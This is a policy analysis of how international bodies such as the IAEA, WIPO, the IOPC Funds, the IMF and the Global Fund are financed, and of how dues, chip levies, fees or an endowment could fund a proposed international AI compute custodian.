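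The United States had paid about 20% of its OPCW dues for the year by mid-October, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ that cites the Washington Post. The American share of all members' dues was 22% between 2018 and 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. If that share is still about 22%, and the United States paid nothing more before Dallafior spoke, its unpaid dues make up roughly 70% of the missing money.

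This appears to be policy, not only slow paperwork. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) discussed reports that Washington was restricting money for both inspectorates, even though the State Department had listed them as directly advancing American security. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) stated that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The United States had also supported zero nominal growth for the OPCW's 2026–2027 budget, so the organisation had little spare money when the dues failed to arrive.

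### Whether funders influence what inspectors find

Carlson and Tilemann call the late payments "bullying behaviour" and fear they will influence the agency's programmes and priorities. Iran makes the more serious accusation that the agency's findings serve Iran's enemies. On 12 June 2025 the Board relied on a report by Grossi's staff to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of making the agency a partner in the war. Grossi replied that his report gave no grounds for military action and that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

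The dispute continued in June 2026, when the Russian Federation (2026) told the Board, on behalf of China, Iran and itself, that the Security Council resolution behind some of Grossi's reporting had expired in October 2025. This objection concerns the reports' legal basis, not the facts in them. The Board's majority disagreed, and on 10 June the Board adopted a resolution, over Russian objections, that commended the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" (IAEA, 2026). This praise is also weak evidence about impartiality, because it came from the governments that wanted the reports.

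Governments can influence the agency in at least three ways: with money, with votes on the Board, and with intelligence about where to look. Iran's accusation would be the same whichever of these its opponents used, but the remedy would differ, because better funding rules would not limit influence through votes or intelligence.

IAEA staff supply the findings, but the governments on its Board vote on what happens next, including whether to report a country to the UN Security Council. Each Board member has one vote, whatever it pays. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

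In 2004 IAEA staff reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council, although it did refer Iran in 2006. South Korea paid far more in dues than Iran, but it was also an American ally, its experiments were much smaller, and it cooperated with the inspectors. Any of these could explain why the Board treated the two countries differently. The staff reported what they had found despite South Korea's larger dues.

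Intelligence affects where inspectors go. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Israel had identified. Israel pays well under 1% of the dues, so this influence cannot have come from money. The agency could also test the information itself by taking samples.

The clearest evidence that funders do not control the agency's findings comes from Iraq. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States was the agency's largest payer, and these findings undercut its case for war two weeks before the invasion. The 10% real increase in the budget came the same year. The agency also kept reporting, for a year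 after President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal, that Iran was within the deal's limits.

The payments in 2026 also do not look like an attempt to buy findings. The two largest payers disagree about Iran, so no finding could satisfy both. The United States has been paying late even while the agency reports much that it wants to hear. In June, Grossi said that Iran had 440 kg of highly enriched uranium that inspectors had been unable to verify for almost a year (IAEA 2026). The United States is also behind on its payments to the UN and the OPCW, which suggests a general policy on international organisations rather than a response to particular findings.

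These cases cannot rule out less visible effects. A government that supplies analysts, software and laboratory time helps determine which questions the agency can answer well. The US government pays for American laboratories to analyse some of the environmental samples on which accusations of secret nuclear work depend. The agency hides the origin of these samples and can send them to laboratories in several countries, which makes deliberate bias difficult. But it would be harder to notice if the agency never developed a technique because no donor wanted it.

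The timing of payments and reports would be better evidence of influence. If a report became milder shortly after a large payment or a threat to withhold one, with no new facts and no Board vote in between, money would be the most likely cause. Earlier drafts would show whether the staff had changed their own conclusions. Records of what prompted each inspection would show whether tips from large payers get more attention than equally good ones from small payers. Comparing results from laboratories in different countries that tested parts of the same sample would show whether a donor's laboratory was biased. The agency keeps most of this material confidential to protect the countries it inspects, so outsiders cannot do these tests, but an auditor with access to the files could.

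A director general's career prospects could also influence the agency's reports, independently of its budget. In November 2025, Argentina nominated Grossi to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for that job. There is no evidence that this changed a report, but a study of payments alone would miss such an influence.

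The IAEA has contradicted its largest funder about another country, but it has rarely faced the hardest case, which is ruling against that funder's own projects. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they accept safeguards only at selected facilities, and the agency does not have to certify that they have no weapons programme. A compute custodian would routinely have to rule against projects in both countries.

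## Income that does not depend on yearly government payments

If the United States stopped paying its dues, the IAEA would lose about a quarter of its regular budget, while the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, would lose about a quarter of 1% of its income. WIPO is safer because companies and inventors pay for most of its work. Other organisations rely on levies, invested capital or pledges that cover several years. None of these sources is completely secure, and most of them give someone new influence over the organisation.

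### Fees for patents and trademarks

A company that wants to protect an invention in thirty countries can begin with one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) instead of thirty separate ones. It pays WIPO a fee for handling the application. WIPO runs similar systems for trademarks and industrial designs.

WIPO expects income of 945 million Swiss francs over two years, according to its *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27*. Fees supply 96% of this, and patent applications alone supply 76%. Members' dues come to 35.2 million francs, less than 4%. Even governments in the highest class of dues, including the United States, each owe about 1.1 million francs a year.

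The forecast of about 560,000 international patent applications over the two years implies an average fee of roughly 1,280 francs. An application lapses if the applicant doesn't pay, so large arrears cannot build up. Applicants usually pay their own national patent office, which passes on WIPO's share. A government could withhold this money, but doing so would obstruct its own inventors.

WIPO's main weakness is that it depends on demand for one service, with patent fees supplying three-quarters of its income. Its expected income is 2.8% lower than in the previous budget, mainly because it expects fewer patent applications than it did two years earlier. New (2018), in *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT*, reported that the organisation was already worried about this dependence.

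Member states still adopt WIPO's budget and set its fees. During negotiations over the current budget, the United States wanted to remove every reference to the UN's development goals, but most other members wanted to keep them and prevailed, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO*. The United States could not put much pressure on them by withholding its dues, because the loss would hardly have affected WIPO.

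WIPO's income depends on its applicants, and well over half of the patent applications come from China, the United States and Japan. WIPO has good reason to give applicants fast service. It has less reason to favour them in substance, because national patent offices decide whether to grant the patents, and WIPO keeps its fee either way. The conflict of interest would be much worse if WIPO also judged the applications and earned more when it approved them.

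Applicants also pay for work they did not ask for. WIPO plans to spend 207 million francs, 23% of its budget, on helping developing countries. This spending gives large applicants and their governments an argument for lower fees.

### Levies on oil, carbon credits and air tickets

A levy charges people for an activity whether or not they want anything from the organisation that receives the money. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which compensate victims of tanker spills, charge companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude oil or heavy fuel oil in a member state in one year (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments report how much each company received, and the secretariat bills the companies directly, so the money does not pass through a national treasury.

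The assembly of member states sets the levy according to what the Funds need. In November 2025 it asked for £8 million for the general fund and £26.5 million for three spills, all due by 1 March 2026. It asked for no money for seven other incidents. The £8 million is a little over half a penny for each of the 1.43 billion tonnes of oil that members received in 2024.

Companies that contribute to the IOPC Funds have paid 98% of what they owe, according to the Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). These companies have no vote, and no country dominates, since receivers in India, the largest group, took in 17% of the oil. The United States and mainland China are outside the system, although Hong Kong is in it. The Funds have therefore managed without the two largest payers to the UN, so their record doesn't show whether either country would let an international body bill its companies.

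The system's weak point is that it relies on governments to report who receives oil, and a government can shield its receivers from a bill by not naming them. At the end of 2025, 30 members had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic had not reported for 26 years. Since 2023 the director has been able to send bills based on estimates.

The Funds also have a penalty for default that, unlike the loss of a vote under Article 19, matters most when a government needs help. If a state is two years behind with its reports, or a company there is two years behind with its payments, the Funds postpone compensation to that state's public authorities. Fishermen and hotel owners can still get their money. At the end of 2025 the penalty applied to 16 states, including Russia, where the cases from two tanker accidents in 2024 are still open.

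A levy collected across borders needs banks that will transfer the money, so some contributors cannot pay even if they want to. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that Iran sought leniency for countries in this position, and that the Funds had waived interest on its debt.

The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, collected a levy in carbon credits. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, developers could earn credits by cutting emissions in poorer countries and sell them to buyers in richer ones. The UN kept 2% of most new credits, which the World Bank sold on the Fund's behalf. No parliament had to approve the payment. The founders originally intended this income to cover the Fund's whole budget, according to the Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling*.

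The plan failed because the price of credits collapsed. For every 1,000 credits a project earned, the Fund received 20, which were worth $400 at $20 each but only $10 at 50 cents each. The price fell by about that much between 2008 and the end of 2012, as recession reduced demand and the European Union, the main market, restricted which credits its companies could use. The levy remained in place, but governments that controlled demand for credits could make it almost worthless.

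The Adaptation Fund now relies on donations, though it was supposed to do without them. For 2025 it sought $300 million and received pledges of $134.93 million, according to the UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention. A new carbon market under the Paris Agreement should give it 5% of the credits, but it was still waiting for that money in June 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *Adaptation Fund enters Paris era with “dire” financial needs* (2026).

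Unitaid, which helps to make new medicines and tests affordable in poorer countries, is funded partly by a levy that does pass through a treasury. In 2006 France began to tax every passenger boarding a flight there and promised 90% of the proceeds to Unitaid. Airlines collect the tax from passengers and pay it to the French state, which then pays Unitaid. France gave $92.6 million of the $156.1 million that Unitaid received in contributions in 2024, according to Unitaid's *Audited financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2025).

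French governments gradually found other uses for the tax. They capped the amount for international causes at €210 million a year, and in 2023 the remaining €163 million went into the general budget. They also increased the number of eligible recipients from three in 2011 to 29 in 2016. From 2017 to 2024, Unitaid received only 12% of the money for international causes from the ticket tax and a similar tax on share purchases, according to Friends of the Global Fund Europe's *Global Solidarity Levies in Real Life* (2025).

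In the 2025 budget, the French parliament raised the ticket tax but stopped reserving any of it for international causes. Passengers now pay up to €120, and Unitaid has to compete with everything else in the French budget. Friends of the Global Fund Europe, an advocacy group, wants the old arrangement back. The tax gave Unitaid steady money for almost two decades, and a three-year agreement protected €85 million a year until the end of 2025. But one parliament could end the arrangement in an ordinary budget, whereas a government would have to leave the treaty to lawfully exempt its oil companies from the IOPC levy.

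### The IMF's loans and gold

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and covers its running costs from its own income. Its members pay in capital according to their quotas but owe no yearly dues. The IMF paper *The Fund's Income Position for FY 2025* (2025) reports lending income of 2.16 billion SDRs, or nearly $3 billion, for the year to April 2025. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, valued against five major currencies. Surcharges on countries that borrow heavily or for a long time supplied 56% of that income.

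The IMF currently earns more than it needs. It expected net income of about $2.5 billion for the year to April 2026, and its administrative budget for the next year is $1.6 billion (Reuters, 2026). A large member therefore can't leave it short of money by paying late. But much of the cost falls on the governments in the worst financial position, which have few votes on how the IMF spends the money.

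Relying on loan interest also works badly when the world economy is doing well. In the early 2000s many emerging economies built up their own reserves so they would not need the IMF again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF)*. Their repayments left the IMF with less interest to pay for all its work, including its economic monitoring of countries that borrowed nothing. By 2008 it expected a $400 million shortfall within a few years, according to IMF (2008). It planned to cut around 400 staff, according to GlobalCapital's *Landmark IMF reform faces tough Congress battle*.

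The IMF decided to create an endowment, a sum it would invest to earn returns it could spend. To fund it, the IMF proposed selling 403.3 tonnes of gold, about an eighth of its holdings. Gold sales need 85% of the votes, and the United States has more than 15%, so it could block the plan. The US representative also could not vote in favour without the approval of Congress, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 08/74* (2008). An endowment protects an organisation if members later refuse to pay, but a powerful member can still block its creation.

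The IMF completed the sales in December 2010 and put 4.4 billion SDRs of the profits into the endowment. It did not start using the returns for administrative costs until 2025. According to the IMF's *The Fund's Income Position for FY 2026*, it took out $208 million for the year to April 2026. That is about an eighth of its administrative budget, and the rest still has to come from lending and other investments.

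That payout is about 3.4% of the original capital. An organisation that needs C dollars a year and can safely spend a fraction r of its endowment each year needs an endowment of C / r. At 3.4%, the UN would need about $100 billion to cover its regular budget of $3.45 billion. The IMF could build its endowment because it already owned gold that had risen greatly in value. Most secretariats own nothing comparable, so they would have to ask governments for decades of dues at once.

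### The IAEA's fuel bank

The IAEA funded a much smaller job with capital provided in advance. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, offered it $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a reserve of reactor fuel. A country could buy from the reserve if a political dispute cut off its normal supply. NTI wanted to reassure countries that they would not need their own enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

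The offer required that, originally within two years, governments contribute another $100 million in money or fuel and the IAEA approve the project. The United States promised about $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge completed the required $100 million in March 2009, after NTI had extended the deadline.

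The IAEA's Board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Some developing countries had worried that suppliers would use the bank to press them to give up enrichment. Kazakhstan agreed to host the bank, which received its fuel in late 2019, thirteen years after NTI's offer. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one large reactor's first load.

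The $150 million was meant to cover the bank's costs for about twenty years, so no donor can close it by missing a payment. A country that buys from the bank must pay the market price in advance, which lets the IAEA replace the fuel. The Director General decides whether a request meets criteria that the Board has already approved, including good standing under safeguards. This gives governments less opportunity to reopen the question of who qualifies when a particular country asks for fuel.

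The bank was financed successfully, but it is hard to judge as a policy because no country is known to have drawn on it. The cost of storing fuel is also much more predictable than the cost of inspections, which can jump when there is a new agreement or a crisis. NTI, a private donor, had unusual influence over what the IAEA did. It put its own project on the agency's agenda by offering a third of the money on condition that others supplied the rest. Once it had paid, however, it could not threaten to withdraw the money over a later decision.

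### Pledges for three years at a time

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria asks donors for money every three years, in rounds called replenishments. It then divides the money among countries largely by how much disease they have and how poor they are. WHO's investment round works similarly. A three-year pledge lets recipients plan, but it is a political promise, and many governments still need their parliaments to release the money each year.

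The table gives the main donors' pledges and payments, in millions, from the Global Fund's *Annual Financial Report 2025*.

| Donor | Pledged for 2023–2025 | Paid by end of 2025 | Share paid | Pledged for 2026–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6,000 | $3,122 | 52% | $4,600 |
| France | €1,596 | €1,173 | 74% | none listed |
| Germany | €1,200 | €1,200 | 100% | €1,000 |
| United Kingdom | £1,000 | £950 | 95% | £850 |
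| Japan | $1,080 | $941 | 87% | ¥81,000 |
| Gates Foundation | $927 | $920 | 99% | $912 |

Donors had announced pledges of $15.85 billion, and the Fund had received $11.89 billion, or 75%. The United States accounted for almost three-quarters of the shortfall. The Fund reports a rate of 86% because it adjusts the pledges before comparing them with payments. One reason for the adjustment may be that American law limits the US contribution to a third of the total, while the $6 billion US pledge was 38% of the announced total.

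Most donors turn their pledges into written agreements. By the end of 2025 the Fund had signed agreements worth $12.22 billion and had received the equivalent of 97% of that. The large loss therefore seems to have come from pledges that donors never put into an agreement, which suggests that an organisation should wait for a signed agreement before committing the money.

The Fund had already promised much of it to countries. In May 2025 it told them to cut their current budgets by $1.43 billion, or 11%, its first mid-cycle reduction across all grants. It says the process went "remarkably smoothly", but this describes how countries made the cuts, not what happened to patients. The Fund held $4.8 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, more than it had paid out in grants that year, so unlike the UN, it had time to shrink before it ran out of money.

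In the next, smaller round, the Fund sought $18 billion for 2026–2028 and had pledges of $12.64 billion by February 2026. France, which had made no pledge by the November summit, cut its contribution by more than half, according to allAfrica's *France Cuts Funding for Global Fund to Fight Aids, TB and Malaria*. The Fund has allocated $10.78 billion to countries for 2027–2029 (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*), about a sixth less than the previous cycle's budgets before they were cut.

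The United States remains by far the largest donor, with 36% of the new pledges. In October 2026 the Fund's board chose Mark Dybul, an American, as executive director, and Sassmannshausen's sources said he had strong support from the US administration. He had also led the Fund before, so his appointment doesn't prove that money decided the choice. But a three-year cycle does not in itself make an organisation less dependent on its largest donor, and it gives that donor a regular occasion to reconsider its contribution.

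### Olof Palme's cap on dues

An organisation could keep its yearly dues but cap each member's share. In October 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested to the UN General Assembly that no state should pay more than about 10% of the budget. He wanted the UN to depend less on any single member, and accepted that the others would have to pay more. He hoped to bring payments closer to the principle of one country, one vote, whereas Kassebaum's amendment two months earlier was meant to match votes to payments.

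The table applies his cap to the present scale and assumes that all other members' rates rise in proportion.

| Member | Present rate | Rate under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 10% |
| China | 20.0% | 10% |
| Japan | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Germany | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| All others together | 41.4% | 57.1% |

Members would find it much harder to run the UN out of cash by withholding their dues. Its three reserves, if full, would cover the missing dues of a member that owes 10% of the total for about 21 months, compared with ten months for the United States today. That is nearly as long as it takes a defaulter to lose its vote under Article 19, so the sanction would have a chance to work before the cash ran out. If the two largest payers both stopped paying, the reserves would last about eleven months.

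But everyone else would pay 38% more. Japan's bill would rise by about $90 million a year and Germany's by about $75 million so that the two richest payers could pay less. This conflicts with the principle that members pay according to their means, and it explains most of the resistance. The United States was also unenthusiastic, because a smaller share would have weakened its claim to influence. The ceiling has since fallen only to 22%.

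### The Volcker-Ogata proposals

In 1993 a panel of financial experts proposed ways to get members to pay their existing UN dues on time. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Shijuro Ogata, a former deputy governor of the Japan Development Bank, led the panel. The Ford Foundation had convened it at the request of Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali. *Financing an Effective United Nations*, the panel's report, recommended that members pay the regular budget in four quarterly instalments instead of one sum in January, and that the UN charge interest on late payments. It also urged governments that paid late because of their own budget calendars to approve the money earlier.

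Quarterly bills would have been easier for treasuries to manage, and the UN would have known by spring which members were falling behind. But members that pay in full in January help keep the UN running while it waits for the rest, and quarterly billing would have let them keep three-quarters of their money for longer. The change would have helped only if late payers had become punctual, so the panel combined it with interest on late payments.

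The Assembly did not adopt either measure. Charging interest is possible, since the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, does it. But the UN's debtors, including the United States and many poorer countries, had a say in the decision. Under consensus budgeting, a few of them could probably have blocked the plan even if most members had wanted it. Interest would also have had little effect on a government that was withholding on purpose, because it could have refused to pay the interest too.

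To build larger reserves, the panel also proposed doubling the Working Capital Fund to $200 million, letting the UN keep its surpluses, and setting up a $400 million reserve for peacekeeping. Members that paid on time had good reason to object, because they would have had to put in more money to cover for those that did not. The Assembly raised the fund to $150 million from 2007 and to $250 million after the transfer in 2022. But the budget has grown so much that $250 million covers only 7% of a year's spending today, whereas $200 million would have covered about 15% under the budget adopted in 1993.

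Volcker and Ogata's panel also considered international taxes and other income that did not come from governments, but advised against them because it thought member states should control the UN's budget and agenda through their dues. Congress's 1999 condition about UN taxes reflected a similar view. A levy or an endowment would have made it harder for governments to cut off the UN's money, but those that valued their control over that money had little reason to provide one.

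## Financing designs for an AI compute custodian

No compute custodian exists, so anyone designing its finances has to reason from other organisations. Governments are still arguing about whether to create anything like it. In September 2026, 21 countries called for stronger oversight of the most powerful AI systems, but the United States and China were not among them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries have signed a treaty for an AI body based in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). OpenAI supports a body led by the United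 States, with China as a member (The Express Tribune, 2026).

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for controlling AI chips as conceptual or in early negotiation, and as dependent on technology that is not yet good enough, such as chips that measure their own use.

### What the proposals say about money

Most proposals describe inspections and limits in detail but give little detail about who would pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible institutions, including one that would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance. It mentions money only in passing, for example when it suggests that a partnership to spread access to AI could pool its members' resources, and it does not discuss dues, reserves or earmarked gifts. It does suggest that only participating countries should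 get access to certain AI technology or computing resources, and a custodian could similarly deny access to members that don't pay.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Participating countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. The paper says aligned states "could invest in the creation" of this organisation but makes no provision for dues, fees or reserves.

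Under that plan, national regulators would do most of the checking, which would keep the international budget small. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also suggests that national rules could require advance approval and that an international agency could harmonise and monitor those rules. The drawback of both plans is that each applicant's own government would pay the people reviewing the applicant's project.

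The closest proposal to a custodian is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that the training runs of some existing models exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

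The draft's article on institutions covers funding in one sentence. The members of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget and decide how to split the cost among themselves. The article sets no ceiling on a member's share, no reserve and no penalty for late payment. Because the Council adopts the budget by consensus, either country could block funding without defaulting by refusing to agree to a budget.

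The fullest discussion of funding is Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024), which reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations. Curl estimates that a body enforcing AI standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. He wants it to be able to do its core work even if it lost all voluntary funding, because it would probably have to make decisions that upset its members. He also thinks a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

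Two proposals from 2026 deal with funding from companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) has the most detailed funding rules, although it covers private organisations that would evaluate AI systems rather than a treaty body. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeat tests and emergencies, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

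*An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter that a private individual drafted with an AI system, asks the AI company Anthropic to provide the first $1 billion for an inspection agency. The money would stay in escrow until a set number of other contributors joined. The letter has no official standing, but it addresses the real problem that nobody wants to pay first. Its solution to dependence on one donor is less convincing. The letter would make payment a condition of recognition as a legitimate developer, and it offers contributors "a hand in writing the rules", among other benefits.

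The UN's financing ideas are mostly for spreading AI rather than restricting it. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a proposed Global Fund for AI, with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from voluntary contributions. Donors might well support a fund that gives countries computing power and training, but they have less reason to contribute voluntarily to a compute custodian that may refuse their own projects.

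### When the payers are also the applicants

The few states and companies that can afford the largest AI projects are the ones that would need a custodian's approval. A custodian would take money from its applicants and also decide whether their projects could go ahead, and neither the IAEA nor WIPO does both.

The custodian would also have to decide quickly. If a company has $10 billion worth of chips awaiting approval, and they lose a quarter of their value each year, each month of delay costs the company about $208 million. That is more than half the yearly budget of a $400 million custodian, and extra reviewers would cost far less. If dues arrived late, the custodian could not postpone its cases the way a development agency can postpone a project.

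### What happens when approval lapses

The effect of withholding funds from a custodian depends on what its rules allow when it fails to reach a decision. An open rule lets a project go ahead unless the custodian objects in time, while a closed rule bars any project from proceeding without a current approval.

Under an open rule, a project goes ahead unless the custodian objects in time, which gives governments a reason not to pay. Suppose the custodian has 60 days to object and receives 25 applications, but a budget cut has left it with enough staff to examine only 10. The other 15 go ahead unexamined. A government that wants a dangerous project to pass can therefore withhold its dues and wait for the deadline instead of persuading the reviewers.

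A closed rule makes the same 15 projects wait, including any in the country that has not paid. At the UN's 22% rate, the United States would owe $88 million a year to a custodian with a $400 million budget. The company in the example above would lose more than that in two weeks of delay, so it would press the US government to pay.

But the closed rule also halts projects in countries that have paid. A government whose companies are behind in AI might stop paying in order to cause a halt. A government that owes a large share of the dues could withhold them until the other members made concessions. Under this pressure, members might suspend the closed rule, which would return the custodian to an open rule.

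A closed rule also needs someone to enforce it. If national governments do so, one that has stopped paying can tell its companies to carry on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal that relies partly on "offline licensing", under which chips would need a valid licence to work. That would make the rule much harder to ignore, but the hardware is not ready for this use. Even if it were, no government would let a budget dispute switch off AI systems that its hospitals and businesses already relied on. A closed rule is therefore more credible for new training runs than for models already in use.

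The MIRI draft combines the two kinds of rule. A run that needs approval cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agree in writing, so either country can block it by withdrawing its inspector. Once the run has started, the rule is effectively open. The treaty's technical body can order a pause if its monitoring finds worrying behaviour, but the run continues if the body cannot pay its monitors. The body may also presume approval for types of work it considers safe, such as medical technology.

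Delay would also weaken the draft's emergency powers. The technical body's Director-General could tighten the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If the Council could not agree in that time, the looser limits would return.

One remedy is to make approvals short. If each one expired after thirty days, a custodian that ran out of money would not leave projects running unsupervised for long. But it would need more staff to renew so many approvals, and running out of money would be even more dangerous.

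A better remedy is for the custodian to stop considering new applications from the country that has not paid, and to use its reserves to keep reviewing projects from countries that have. Under a closed rule, this would halt the defaulter's projects without halting everyone else's. It works only if the reserves are large enough to cover the shortfall.

### Four ways to raise $400 million a year

A budget of $400 million is only an illustration, near the top of Curl's range and roughly the size of the IAEA's regular budget. The real cost would depend heavily on which projects needed approval. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set limits on computing. The thresholds at which they would ban training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

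The custodian's costs would probably also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep controlling the same capabilities, the custodian would have to lower its compute limits and review more projects.

**Dues.** The table splits $400 million among members using the UN's current scale, first with its 22% ceiling and then with the 10% cap Palme suggested. The last two rows show the reserves needed to replace missing dues for two years, about as long as a member that stops paying can keep its vote under a rule like Article 19.

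| | 22% ceiling | 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States pays | $88 million | $40 million |
| China pays | $80 million | $40 million |
| All others pay | $232 million | $320 million |
| Reserve to replace American dues for two years | $176 million | $80 million |
| Reserve to replace American and Chinese dues for two years | $336 million | $160 million |

The lower ceiling of 10% halves the reserve the custodian needs, but other members pay $88 million a year more so that the two leading AI powers can pay less. The ceiling also requires a broad membership. With ten members, each would have to pay exactly 10%, and a body with only two, like the Council in the MIRI draft, could not use the ceiling.

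Curl would rather link dues to what each member gains from the organisation. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. A custodian could similarly charge by the computing capacity in each country. That seems fair, since the countries with the most chips would create the most work. But a country with half the world's AI chips would then owe half the budget, so the scheme would still need the cap Curl recommends.

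**A levy on chips.** Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, as Xinhua reported in November 2026. At that rate its data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year, and a 0.1% levy on them would raise about $430 million. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the levy on one chip would have been about $31.

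The levy is also easier to define than most AI taxes, because a chip is a physical product with a price and a buyer. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that governments have struggled to say what they would tax, with "tokens" (the pieces of text that language models process) and "robots" among the candidates.

The levy's main financial weakness is that chip sales can change quickly. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, so the same levy would have raised only about $215 million a year earlier, and its revenue would fall back to that level if sales halved. Members could set the rate each year according to the custodian's needs, as the IOPC Funds do with oil.

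The political weakness is harder to fix. Nvidia is an American company, so Congress could forbid it to pay. A levy collected at the factory would give this power to Taiwan instead, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the custodian would need a special arrangement to collect there. If the custodian billed chip buyers, more governments would be involved, but most of the money would probably still come from the leading AI countries.

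Curl suggests charging fees for audits. He estimates that about 45 companies can build their own large AI models and that an audit might cost each about $200,000. This would raise $9 million, a little over 2% of the custodian's budget. To cover the whole budget, each company would have to pay an average of $8.9 million, a small amount compared with the cost of delay.

The amount that fees raise is less of a problem than their effect on the custodian's interests. A strict custodian loses income if companies stop applying because they expect a refusal. If governments ban the largest training runs, as MIRI proposes, the custodian loses the fees from those runs but must still pay inspectors to look for secret ones. It could reduce its interest in approvals by charging before the review and keeping the fee whatever it decides, but it would still need applications for income.

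An **endowment** that paid out 4% a year would need $10 billion of capital to cover the custodian's $400 million annual budget. At the IMF's recent payout of about 3.4%, it would need almost $12 billion. Either sum is several times the UN's target for its Global Fund for AI, but small compared with chip sales. A 1% levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise $10 billion in less than two and a half years.

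An endowment would protect the custodian from missed payments, but it would not grow to match the custodian's workload. If the budget rose to $600 million, the same payout would cover only two-thirds of it.

A smaller fund gives much less protection. Meta put $130 million, meant to cover six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that the trust still needs further payments from Meta. The company cannot take back the money it has given, but it can decide whether the Board continues once that money runs out.

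### How each design would cope with lost money

A mix of dues and an endowment could combine the strengths of both. Dues with a 10% ceiling could pay half of the $400 million, and an endowment of $5 billion could pay the other half. A chip levy of 0.4% could build that endowment in about three years and then end. Any fees would go into the reserve, so no salary would depend on them.

The table compares this mix with the other designs. Each design except the pure endowment has a reserve of $400 million, enough for one year. The two columns on the right apply the survival formula (reserves divided by the income lost each year). The table assumes that American companies pay the entire levy, and that American applicants pay 60% of the fees and Chinese applicants 30%. These shares are guesses, chosen to show how a concentrated industry would affect the result.

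| Design | Most the US could leave unpaid in one year | Reserves last if the US stops | Reserves last if the US and China stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues, 22% ceiling | $88 million | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Dues, 10% ceiling | $40 million | 10 years | 5 years |
| Chip levy | $400 million | 1 year | 1 year |
| User fees | $240 million | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Endowment of $10 billion | None | No limit | No limit |
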